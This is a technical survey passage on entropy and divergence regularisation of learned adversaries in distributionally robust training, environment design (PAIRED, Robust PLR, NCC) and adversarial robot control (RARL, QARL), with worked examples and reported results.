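Michel and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.01. At that temperature, a difference of 0.05 in loss multiplies an example's weight by about 148, so $q^*$ is nearly a point mass on the hardest examples. Yet changing $\tau$ had much less effect than changing the adversary's learning rate. On the BiasedSST validation data, worst-group accuracy was 39.7% at a $\tau$ of 0.1 and 44.7% at both 0.01 and 0.001, whereas it was 28.6%, 44.7% and 25.6% at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. The adversary therefore probably stayed spread out because the language model moved slowly towards a target that changed with every batch, and because it could not make one sentence more probable without doing the same for similar sentences, rather than because of the fixed penalty.

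The results also depended on when training stopped. On BiasedSST, choosing the classifier with the best average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Michel and colleagues instead saved the adversary after every pass over the data, computed each saved classifier's validation loss under every saved adversary's weights, and chose the classifier whose highest loss was lowest. Testing against old adversaries also guards against cycling. This rule raised worst-group accuracy to 32.2%, while choosing with knowledge of the groups gave 51.0%.

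They excluded any saved adversary whose estimated KL divergence from the data exceeded $\log 10$. An adversary that puts equal weight on a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples has a divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$, so this threshold allows it to concentrate on as little as a tenth of the data. Thresholds from $\log 5$ to $\log 20$ all seemed to work.

Group labels for only the validation data can help as much as the adversary does. On FDCL18, using these labels to choose when to stop raised the result of ordinary training from 19.6% to 34.1%. The language-model adversary reached 30.3% without the labels and 47.6% with them.

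### Replacing the language model with a ratio

Since training uses only the ratio $q_\phi/q_{\phi_0}$, a network can output the ratio directly. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, used an adversary that resembles the classifier and gives each example a score $f_\phi(x,y)$. A softmax over the $n$ examples in the batch turns the scores into weights $w_i$, and the adversary maximises

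$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i L_i - \tau\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\log w_i.$$

The second sum is minus the entropy of the weights, so plain entropy is a suitable regulariser again. The adversary now chooses from a list of real examples, and the uniform distribution over that list is the empirical data distribution. Batching also limits collapse, because even if one example receives all the weight in every batch, it is a different example each time. The random candidate sets of Cai and Wang kept their generator's output varied in much the same way.

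The new method needs no density, reversed divergence or running average for $Z$, and the adversary shares the classifier's learning rate, which leaves only $\tau$ to tune. Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.7% on BiasedSST and from 30.3% to 53.5% on FDCL18. The FDCL18 result is close to the 55.2% reached with known groups, although average accuracy fell to 76.6%. The method also works on images, for which a generative adversary had been too slow. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour from face photographs, worst-group accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary training and 89.2% with known groups.

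If the adversary could set each weight freely, the optimal weights would be a softmax of the losses, which is the method in the third row of the table. The learned adversary does better partly because it is less able to single out individual examples. Mislabelled items, which are the invalid examples here, have high losses. When Michel and colleagues gave 10% of the BiasedSST training examples random labels, average accuracy fell by about 20 points with weights computed from the loss, but by about 5 with the learned adversary. Positive reviews that begin with "so" were 2.5% of the original data, but 26% of the examples that the learned adversary weighted most heavily and 9% of those with the highest losses.

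In a toy problem, solving the inner maximisation more exactly, by taking extra adversary steps between classifier updates, lowered worst-group accuracy, and with 100 steps training failed to converge. This happened even when both players were linear, where any resting point of simultaneous updates is a solution of the game. The two-attack game behaves the same way when the adversary responds fully at every step and the temperature is too low for the classifier's step size.

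### A divergence limit instead of a regulariser

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, argue that a suitable limit makes any further regulariser unnecessary. Adversarial training leaves some kinds of image much less protected than others. One CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 71.9% of attacked ships but only 21.2% of attacked cats. Their method, class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), perturbs images by the usual gradient attack and adds an adversary that sets a weight $w_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, subject to

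$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k=1}^K \frac{(w_k - 1/K)^2}{1/K} = K\sum_{k=1}^K w_k^2 - 1 \;\le\; \eta.$$

If one class has all the weight, this chi-squared divergence is $K-1$, which is 9 for ten classes and 99 for a hundred. Zhi and colleagues set the limit $\eta$ to 0.3 for a smaller classifier and 0.8 for a larger one, which already excludes collapse. With ten classes, no class can receive more than about 26% of the weight at $\eta = 0.3$, or about 37% at $\eta = 0.8$.

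The argument is sound, but the limit is itself a regulariser. The quantity $1/\sum_k w_k^2$ is an effective number of classes, and the constraint keeps it at or above $K/(1+\eta)$, or 7.7 of the ten at $\eta = 0.3$. The entropy floor of Bose and colleagues gives the same kind of guarantee. The limit also needs tuning, because worst-class accuracy rose and then fell as $\eta$ increased from 0.1 to 2. At 0.3, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class under AutoAttack was 32.3%, compared with 18.8% for standard adversarial training and 30.9% for the best competing method. Average accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 47.0% for standard adversarial training. None of the competing methods used a KL penalty, so the results don't show that the limit works better than one.

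The limit also lacks one benefit of an entropy term. CODAT's weights have the closed form

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k - \bar R}{s}\right),$$

where $R_k$ is the loss on class $k$ under attack, and $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these losses over the classes. Because the formula divides by $s$, a tiny difference between classes has the same effect as a large one. With two classes and $\eta = 0.3$, the harder class gets 77% of the weight however small its lead, and the weights swap abruptly when the other class becomes harder. An entropy term with a fixed coefficient would make that change gradual. The formula can also give negative weights, since its derivation does not enforce $w_k \ge 0$. At $\eta = 0.8$ this happens to any class whose loss is more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean, and training then raises the loss on that class.

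### Whether the argument extends to generated inputs

For an adversary that outputs inputs from a discrete set, such as sentences, the definitions of entropy and KL divergence give

$$H(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \log\frac{1}{m} - \kappa,$$

where $m$ is the largest probability that the reference distribution $p$ gives to any single input. A KL limit therefore guarantees variety if $\kappa$ is well below $\log(1/m)$. For an adversary that weights $N$ training examples, $m$ is $1/N$, and a limit of $\log 10$ keeps the entropy at or above $\log(N/10)$. The argument thus carries over to both methods of Michel and colleagues in principle, but neither enforces the limit during training.

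For a generator that writes its own text, the guarantee depends on the reference. At a perplexity of 49.8, a typical 20-token review has a probability of about $e^{-78}$, so any limit below 78 prevents the generator from always writing that review. But if the reference gives a stock reply a probability of 10%, the limit must be below $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to prevent the generator from always writing that reply.

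A limit that stops a generator from repeating a single text can still let it produce only one type of text. If a tenth of the reference questions are about percentages, a generator that produces only those has a divergence of 2.3, and the entropy of its output may be very high. CODAT avoids this problem because its adversary weights the types themselves.

Enforcing the limit is also harder for a generator than for ten class weights. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, estimate the divergence from samples and raise the penalty's weight whenever the estimate exceeds the limit. They note that this generally finds an approximate stationary point, with no guarantee that it is the worst case. They use the Sinkhorn divergence, which depends on how far probability has to move and so is finite even for a point mass. With squared distances and little smoothing,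 the divergence of a point mass at the centre of the reference distribution is about equal to that distribution's total variance, and any limit above this allows complete collapse.

The direction of a KL limit also matters. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, object that both methods of Michel and colleagues confine the adversary to inputs that the data distribution already contains. They limit $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ instead, so that a generator can produce new inputs. This divergence is infinite if the generator gives zero probability to anything that occurs in the real data, so limiting it strongly guards against collapse. But the limit does little to prevent invalid examples, since a generator that copies the data half the time and writes nonsense the other half has a divergence of only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

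## Mazes and race tracks designed for a reinforcement-learning agent

A maze is valid if someone can get from the start to the goal. This gives a way to check the output of a network that designs whole mazes, which has no original photograph to stay close to and no list of real examples to choose from. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) builds the test into the reward of the adversary, the network that designs the mazes. Its method, PAIRED, trains the adversary to design mazes for an agent, a second network that moves through them and learns from reward. Researchers call this kind of training unsupervised environment design, and each maze or race track a level.

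### Why paying for failure produces unsolvable mazes

The mazes have 13 × 13 = 169 free cells inside a border of walls. The level designer, which is the learned adversary here, places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, and picks one of the 169 cells each time. The agent sees only a small patch of cells. If it reaches the goal at step $M$ of at most $T$, its reward is

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{M}{T},$$

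and otherwise it gets nothing.

In plain minimax training, the designer's reward is the negative of the agent's return (the agent's total reward in an episode). The designer gets the highest possible reward by walling in the goal, which takes only two walls if the goal is in a corner. Unlike the reward for a difficult but solvable maze, this reward never falls as the agent learns.

PAIRED therefore adds another agent, the antagonist, which plays the same levels. The agent that training is meant to make robust is the protagonist. The designer's pay is the regret,

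$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}),$$

where $U$ is the return. Four invented mazes with $T = 250$ show the difference.

| Maze | Protagonist's return | Antagonist's return | Designer's pay under minimax | Designer's pay under regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, both arrive in 10 steps | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Detour, only the antagonist arrives, in 50 steps | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
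| Long maze, only the antagonist arrives, in 200 steps | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the designer's reward is regret, the maze with the sealed goal gives it no more reward than the open room. The detour gives it more than the long maze because the antagonist gets more reward for a quick solution. Dennis and colleagues therefore expect the designer to propose the easiest mazes that the protagonist still fails, and to move on to harder ones as the protagonist learns.

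Each round of training has five steps:

1. The designer builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the protagonist to lower the regret and the antagonist to raise it. Both can also train on their ordinary returns.
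5. Reinforcement learning updates the designer to raise the regret.

Because the regret estimate uses the antagonist's best return, it also rewards mazes of intermediate difficulty. Suppose both agents solve a maze half the time and play four episodes each. Ignoring speed, the antagonist has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 even though the agents are equally good.

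### What the guarantee covers

Dennis and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the protagonist minimises its highest regret over all levels. The proof treats the designer and the antagonist as one player and assumes that together they have found their best response. In practice the antagonist is still learning. If it and the protagonist both fail a solvable maze, the regret is zero and the designer gets no reward for building that maze.

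Another theorem gives conditions under which a policy that minimises its highest regret succeeds wherever success is possible. One condition is that the gap between the lowest reward for success and the highest reward for failure exceeds the range of rewards for success. The maze reward doesn't satisfy this condition, because a success earns between 0.1 and almost 1 and a failure earns 0. Taking 200 unnecessary steps in an easy maze adds 0.72 to the regret, while failing a maze whose quickest solution takes 200 steps adds only 0.28.

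PAIRED did much better than the alternatives on human-designed mazes. Its protagonists solved the maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and the one called Maze in 18%. Agents from minimax training solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. The PAIRED and minimax designers both had an entropy coefficient of 0.1 in these runs, so the entropy term did not make up for rewarding the minimax designer when the agent failed.

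### Sparse mazes and easy tracks

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found that PAIRED often performs worse than its theory suggests. The designer gets one reward per level, after it has set more than 169 parameters by their count. In one of their tasks, it makes 27 choices among 169 cells to place 25 walls, the goal and the agent, and it has to learn from that single reward which choices were good. The reward also changes as the two agents learn.

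With the default entropy coefficient of 0 for the designer and both agents, the designer's entropy fell sharply in the 25-wall task and its mazes became sparse, often empty. Low entropy probably leads to sparse mazes partly because a wall placed on an occupied cell has no effect. Placing 25 walls uniformly at random fills about 23 cells, while a designer that keeps choosing the same five cells fills at most five. Both agents solve sparse mazes about equally well, so the regret is close to zero and the designer learns little about what else to build.

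Training failed differently in car racing, where the designer sets 12 control points and a closed track runs through them. The designer's tracks became simple loops that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist could not drive even after 5 million training steps. The regret therefore stayed high, so training did not push the designer to change. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) had already reported in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that PAIRED's tracks tend to be simple and happen to favour the antagonist.

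These tracks are valid, and the protagonist does fail on them. But regret measures how much the protagonist could improve on a level, and the protagonist may be unable to learn from that level. The covariance account predicts that collapse is most persistent when the model never changes, and a protagonist that has stopped learning nearly meets that condition.

### The entropy bonus and imitation

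Mediratta and colleagues trained the designer and both agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and added an entropy bonus to all three. The coefficients were 0.05 for the designer and 0.005 for the agents in mazes with 0 to 60 walls, 0.01 and 0.005 in the 25-wall mazes, and 0.1 and 0.05 in car racing. In PPO the bonus usually applies to each choice separately, so it pushes the designer towards placing walls at random.

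A uniform distribution is a much safer reference for these mazes than for text, because 25 randomly placed walls usually leave a path to the goal. But this depends on how the designer builds the maze. Dennis and colleagues also tried a designer that goes through the cells in order and puts the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. Placing the agent or the goal again moves it to the new cell. With this designer, the mazes that agents solved had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the usual designer. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained designer produced too many impossible mazes. Random choices may also have left the agent and the goal close together, among the last few cells. An entropy bonus would pull this designer towards such trivial mazes.

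Mediratta and colleagues' other remedy was to have the protagonist imitate the antagonist. At regular intervals, the protagonist's loss included the KL divergence between the antagonist's action probabilities and the protagonist's. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitated the protagonist.

They compared these variants with two methods without a learned designer. Robust PLR, from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, selects difficult levels from randomly generated ones. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the levels it selects. The maze columns show the mean share of episodes solved on 12 test mazes, and the last column shows the mean return on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

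| Method | 25-wall mazes | 0–60-wall mazes | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| With entropy | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| With one-way imitation | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| With two-way imitation | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| With entropy and one-way imitation | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| With entropy and two-way imitation | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Robust PLR | 0.64 | – | 531 |
| ACCEL | – | 0.61 | – |

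The best PAIRED variant in every column includes the entropy bonus, although the most useful form of imitation varies by task. In the 0–60-wall mazes, one-way imitation without the high entropy bonus did almost as well as the bonus. The published settings include non-zero entropy coefficients for the imitation methods, but do not make clear whether these apply only to the versions that combine imitation with the high entropy bonus, so the imitation-only versions may also have included some entropy regularisation.

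### Whether the designer's entropy caused the gain

The car-racing gain is too large to be chance, with ten training runs per method and standard errors of 15 for PAIRED and 6 for the entropy version. The 25-wall result comes from five runs. Mediratta and colleagues label its uncertainties as standard deviations, but in several entries the uncertainty equals the mean, as in 0.20 ± 0.20. The standard error equals the mean when one run in five succeeds and the rest score zero. If the uncertainties are standard errors, the rise from 0.24 to 0.45 is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

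Three of the 12 test mazes were also used to choose the settings. The averages over the other nine are 0.23 for PAIRED, 0.48 with entropy, 0.58 with entropy and one-way imitation, and 0.63 for Robust PLR. Reusing those three mazes therefore doesn't explain the gain.

The harder problem is that the designer and the agents received the bonus at the same time. A bonus for the agents makes them try more actions, which could improve their navigation without any change to the mazes. This explanation is especially plausible in car racing, where the protagonist was stuck in poor driving habits that more exploration might have broken. The levels did become more complex with the bonus, but this could be due either to the designer's entropy or to a more capable protagonist, which would force the designer to build harder levels.

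Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the designer with a search procedure that edits levels at random and has no learned weights, so the bonus could act only on the agents. With one-way imitation, adding the bonus lowered the mean solved rate in the 0–60-wall mazes from 0.79 to 0.61, over ten runs. This suggests that the agents' share of the bonus was not what helped in the original set-up, but the evidence is indirect, because the levels came from a different source and nobody had tuned the combination. A direct test would give the bonus to the designer alone and then to the agents alone.

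Part of the repair restored a setting from the original work that the later default had dropped. Dennis and colleagues had already chosen a designer coefficient of 0.1 for their transfer experiments, while 0 worked best when they selected for the longest path the agent could solve.

### Selecting from random levels

Robust PLR avoids collapse of the designer by not training one. It draws random levels and keeps those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer, which held 4,000 levels in the maze experiments. At each step it does one of two things:

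- It draws a new random level, runs the agent on it without updating the agent, and stores the level if its score is high enough.
- It picks a level from the buffer, trains the agent on it, and updates the level's score.

A theorem of Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supports leaving the new random levels out of training, although the agent then learns from less data. Suppose a share $p$ of training uses levels that maximise regret and the rest uses random ones. At equilibrium, the agent's highest regret is within $2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$ of the lowest possible, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. This margin is zero when all training uses regret-maximising levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the levels are random, the margin is 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

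Selection also adapts faster than a trained designer. When the agent masters a level, that level's score drops and another replaces it, whereas a designer's probabilities change only through many gradient updates. But selection can find only levels that the random generator produces, and randomly scattered walls are very unlikely to form a long corridor with many turns. ACCEL's edits reduce this problem by building up complex levels one small change at a time.

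In the 25-wall mazes, Robust PLR and the best repaired PAIRED differed by less than their combined uncertainty. In the 0–60-wall mazes, ACCEL did somewhat better than any PAIRED variant with a learned designer, but it had 400 million steps of play and 20,000 gradient updates, while the PAIRED variants had 250 million and 30,000. A learned designer clearly won only in car racing, with the help of two-way imitation. Selection and editing remain in use, for instance in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), whose adversaries keep a buffer of high-regret levels.

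### Entropy-regularised design since 2024

Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, returned to generating levels but changed the generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, following a network's estimate of $\nabla_x \log q(x)$, the direction in which a level becomes more probable. *TRACED* (2025) describes how their method, ADD, starts from uniformly sampled levels and adds the gradient of an estimated regret $R(x)$ at every step. The combined direction is

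$$\nabla_x\left[\log q(x) + \frac{R(x)}{\lambda}\right],$$

which is the gradient of the logarithm of $q(x)\exp(R(x)/\lambda)$. The sampler therefore aims, approximately, at the exponential form with the uniform levels as the reference. Policy-gradient updates cannot make this generator collapse, because it learns its network in advance and regret only steers it. But another learned network supplies the regret estimate, and the sampler may seek out levels on which that estimate is too high.

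Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, combined entropy with selection. Their adversary, in a method called NCC, is a list of probabilities $y_i$ over a buffer of 4,000 levels. It maximises the usual entropy-regularised objective, with the score $s_i$ of each level in place of the loss. Each update moves every probability in the direction

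$$s_i - \lambda(1 + \log y_i)$$

and then adjusts the list so that the probabilities are valid and sum to 1. This direction lacks the factor $y_i$ of a softmax policy-gradient update, so a level with almost no probability can recover as soon as its score rises. The price is that NCC has to score the whole buffer at every update.

The entropy term also gives a convergence guarantee, which PAIRED lacks. The second derivative of the objective with respect to $y_i$ is $-\lambda/y_i$, which is never above $-\lambda$, so the objective curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak. If the adversary learns much faster than the agent, training finds parameters at which the gradient of the agent's regularised worst-case objective is smaller than $\epsilon$. The number of updates is at most of the order of

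$$\frac{\Delta \ell^3}{\lambda^2\epsilon^2} + \frac{\ell^3}{\lambda\epsilon^4},$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the agent starts from the optimum and $\ell$ how abruptly the gradients can change. The bound grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

A small gradient means only that no small change to the agent would help much, so the agent may still be far from the best one. The theorem also assumes a fixed buffer in which every level keeps a minimum probability, and that minimum already prevents complete collapse. The practical version usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones during training and often uses scores for which the theorem doesn't hold.

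Monette and colleagues tested NCC with ten runs per method. In 60-wall mazes, where they could compute the true regret, NCC trained on regret was clearly the most reliable method on the hardest solvable levels. The entropy coefficient was 0.032, which makes a level about 23 times as probable as one whose regret is 0.1 lower. In Craftax, a survival game, NCC with a coefficient that shrank during training did about as well as a simpler selection method using a similar score. The largest gain came in XLand-Minigrid, a varied set of grid tasks, but the coefficient there was 0, so entropy regularisation cannot explain it. The experiments compare whole methods and not different values of $\lambda$, so they do not show how much the entropy term contributed in the other two tasks.

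### Criticism of regret as a measure of difficulty

True regret can be computed only when the best possible return on every level is known, which is the case only in simple settings such as small mazes. Robust PLR can instead estimate regret as the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus the return it now predicts. This estimate is about zero for unsolvable levels, but also for solvable levels that the agent has never solved, where true regret may be close to 1. PAIRED also underestimates regret on solvable levels when the antagonist fails too. Researchers are still working on better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

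*No Regrets* (2024) proposes a score called learnability, which equals $p(1-p)$ for an agent that solves a level with probability $p$. It is 0.25 at a solve rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. Computing it requires no antagonist, and it would have been zero for the tracks that the protagonist could never complete. But the game is no longer zero-sum, because an agent that improves from 10% to 50% on a level also raises the adversary's score. The convergence theorem of Monette and colleagues therefore no longer applies.

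Even exact regret can be a poor objective for the adversary when the agent cannot see everything it needs. Suppose a maze has two identical-looking corridors and only one leads to the goal. A policy made for that maze goes straight to the goal, but an agent that must also handle the version with the corridors swapped has to guess, so some regret always remains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the adversary may choose only such levels, which stops learning even if the agent could still improve on others. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, refines the objective so that learning continues on those other levels.

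An entropy term partly protects against this stagnation. If one level has an irreducible regret of 0.3 and another has a regret of 0.2 that training could remove, an unregularised adversary never chooses the second. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the exponential form gives the second level 12% of the probability. That share shrinks when levels with irreducible regret far outnumber the useful ones.

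## Disturbance forces in simulated robot control

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, a method that trains an adversary to push a simulated robot while the robot learns to walk or balance. The adversary acts throughout the episode, whereas a level designer makes all its choices before the agent starts. RARL addresses differences between simulators and the real world. For example, a robot trained on carpet may later have to walk on ice, or its body may be heavier than the simulated one. These differences act like extra forces on the robot, so a robot that withstands well-chosen pushes should also cope with wrong values for mass and friction.

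### Training against pushes

The protagonist controls the robot's joints. At each moment, it and the adversary observe the same state, such as the joint angles and speeds, and act simultaneously. The protagonist receives the task's reward, and the adversary receives its negative. Training alternates between updating the protagonist for some iterations with the adversary frozen and updating the adversary with the protagonist frozen. If the adversary stayed frozen, the protagonist could overfit to its particular pushes.

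The designer chooses where the forces act, for example on the feet of a two-legged walker. With a cart balancing a pole, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction the cart was already moving, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

Pinto and colleagues used RARL to train 50 protagonists per task from different random starts and compared them with protagonists trained without an adversary. Even when tested without disturbances, the RARL protagonists had a higher average reward on all four harder tasks. The best single policies differed less, with RARL's ahead on two tasks (5,444 against 5,093 and 5,854 against 5,418), slightly behind on two and level on the easiest. RARL also did better against a newly trained adversary and under most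 changes of mass and friction.

### An adversary that is too strong too early

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from achieving the task. For example, a robot might have to swing a pole upright and get a reward only while the pole is up. If the adversary learns to keep the pole down before the robot has ever raised it, every episode earns zero and the robot has no reward signal to learn from. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, describe the same imbalance, in which the adversary converges faster than the protagonist and its disturbances become too aggressive.

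Both policies can also settle at a poor solution. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to cross a maze while an adversary blew wind at it. The policy trained with RARL did not reach the goal. They also cite work in which RARL was unstable on linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest control problems.

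QARL starts with a nearly random adversary and gradually makes it more effective. A random adversary pushes as hard as a trained one but rarely at the worst moment or in the worst direction, so the protagonist can learn the task first.

### Quantal response equilibrium

QARL is based on the quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics. It is a softened form of the Nash equilibrium in which each player uses every action but gives better ones a higher probability. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) credits the concept to McKelvey and Palfrey in 1995. In the usual version, the probabilities have the exponential form.

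Suppose a robot braces against a push from the left or the right. It earns 2 if it correctly braces against a left push, 1 if it correctly braces against a right push, and 0 if it guesses wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that it braces left and $q$ the probability that the adversary pushes from the left. If both have temperature $\lambda$, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2q-(1-q)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2p-(1-p)}{\lambda}\right).$$

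At a very high temperature both players choose at random. At $\lambda = 1$, $p$ is 52% and $q$ is 36%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, $p$ is 36% and $q$ is 31%, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero both approach the Nash equilibrium of one third.

The same equilibrium solves an entropy-regularised game. Write $\mu$ for the protagonist's policy, $\nu$ for the adversary's and $J$ for the protagonist's expected return. Reddi and colleagues use the objective

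$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; J(\mu,\nu) + \lambda_p H(\mu) - \lambda_a H(\nu),$$

with separate temperatures for the protagonist and the adversary. In state $s$, the equilibrium adversary applies force $f$ with a probability density proportional to $\exp(-Q(s,f)/\lambda_a)$, where $Q$ is the value to the protagonist of everything that follows that push. The entropy term applies to each state separately.

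Reddi and colleagues call an adversary with a temperature near zero fully rational, which they describe as acting without noise. But a fully rational player may still have to randomise, as both players do at the Nash equilibrium of the bracing example. An adversary that always makes the best push against the current robot could cycle in that example, as in the earlier two-attack game.

A high temperature also changes the game's solution. *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2023) cites a bound for games with finite sets of actions $A_1$ and $A_2$. The regularised equilibrium is within $\epsilon$ of optimal in the original game if

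$$\lambda \le \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2(\log|A_1| + \log|A_2|)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Take the value of 0.99 that Reddi and colleagues use, and suppose each player has ten actions and each step pays at most 1, so that returns cannot exceed 100. A temperature of 0.05 then guarantees only that the solution is within 46 of optimal, while 0.001 guarantees that it is within 0.9. Robot forces vary continuously, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why one might lower the temperature during training.

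### The falling-temperature curriculum

QARL trains both policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning method that includes an entropy term and approximates the exponential form for continuous actions. The adversary's network receives the temperature as an input, so one network can represent adversaries of every degree of randomness. The method draws the temperature from a gamma distribution $p_\omega$, a distribution over positive numbers, and gradually moves that distribution towards zero. Each of the 200 iterations has five steps:

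1. Draw several temperatures from $p_\omega$.
2. For each temperature, let the two policies play and update the adversary, with the protagonist frozen.
3. Repeat the play at the same temperatures and update the protagonist, with the adversary frozen. The protagonist also receives the adversary's temperature as an input.
4. Estimate the protagonist's return from test episodes.
5. Once there are enough test episodes, choose new parameters $\omega$ by solving

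$$\min_\omega \mathrm{KL}(p_\omega \,\|\, p_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\lambda_a \sim p_\omega}[J(\lambda_a)] \ge \xi, \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_\omega \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The objective lowers the temperature, the first constraint keeps the protagonist's return above a threshold $\xi$, and the second prevents sudden changes. The mean temperature starts at 0.05, and its target is 0.001. With the chosen limit of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first update can lower the mean only to about 0.043, and reaching the target takes at least a dozen updates.

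The performance constraint is loose. For the walker, the threshold $\xi$ is 10, while the trained protagonist earns 336 against a strong adversary. The threshold therefore protects against a complete breakdown but does not match the adversary's difficulty to the protagonist's skill. The constraint mattered more for the one-legged hopper, which had a threshold of 5 and a final return of 46. The hopper's temperature fell while the protagonist's return was above the threshold, and rose or stayed level while it was below.

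A temperature of 0.05 makes the adversary nearly random only if its pushes differ little in their effect on the return. If one push lowers the return by 1 more than another, the exponential form makes it about 500 million times as probable. The adversary is close to random at first mainly because an untrained robot earns little return whichever push it receives. As the robot improves, the effects of different pushes diverge, so the adversary would become more selective even at a constant temperature.

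### Results on 15 control tasks

Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 tasks with ten training runs each. They measured performance by freezing the trained protagonist and training a new adversary against it. They measured robustness by removing the adversary and varying physical properties such as mass and friction. The baselines included SAC with no adversary, RARL, and Force-Curriculum, which uses QARL's automatic schedule to raise the adversary's maximum force instead of lowering its temperature.

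In each cell of the table, the first number is the average return against the new adversary and the second is the average return under changed physics.

| Task | SAC, no adversary | RARL | Force-Curriculum | QARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole, sparse reward | 188 / 121 | 47 / 40 | 67 / 110 | 203 / 197 |
| Walker | 329 / 239 | 308 / 263 | 297 / 266 | 336 / 308 |
| Hopper | 42 / 23 | 40 / 23 | 14 / 19 | 46 / 43 |
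| Cheetah | 312 / 230 | 316 / 245 | 307 / 264 | 340 / 276 |

On three of these four tasks, RARL's protagonists did worse under attack than protagonists trained without an adversary. The gap was largest on the pole task, where the sparse reward makes it easy for an adversary to block learning early in training. Over all 15 tasks, RARL performed 5.7% worse than SAC, and QARL performed 4.2% better. Under changed physics, both beat SAC, QARL by 48.7% and RARL by 10.1%. RARL's results may differ from the original ones because Reddi and colleagues used a different learning algorithm or because they deliberately made the forces strong.

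In the maze, QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others. It could still reach the goal in wind four times as strong as in training. Of the other methods, only Force-Curriculum managed this, and only sometimes.

### Fixed against falling temperature

Reddi and colleagues compared four temperature schedules for QARL by robustness to changed physics. Their automatic schedule scored 28 on the hopper and 260 on the cheetah. A linear fall in temperature scored 19 and 233, a single adjustable temperature in place of a distribution scored 22 and 218, and drawing only one temperature per iteration scored 13 and 241. The published comparisons do not include QARL at a fixed temperature.

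The automatic schedule was best on both tasks, but its hopper score differed by 15 points from the 43 it had scored in the main comparison. That difference is as large as the widest gap between schedules on the same task, so the ranking on the hopper is uncertain. Reddi and colleagues also varied the limit $\varepsilon$. If the limit was too small, the adversary was still too random at the end of training, and if it was too large, the adversary's behaviour changed too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt.

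The adversary in the RARL baseline also used SAC, so the baseline cannot serve as a run without entropy regularisation. SAC adjusts the temperature to hold the entropy near a target, here −1 for each component of the force. If each component runs from −1 to 1, a uniform distribution over about 18% of the range has this entropy. The main comparison is therefore between two ways of setting the temperature.

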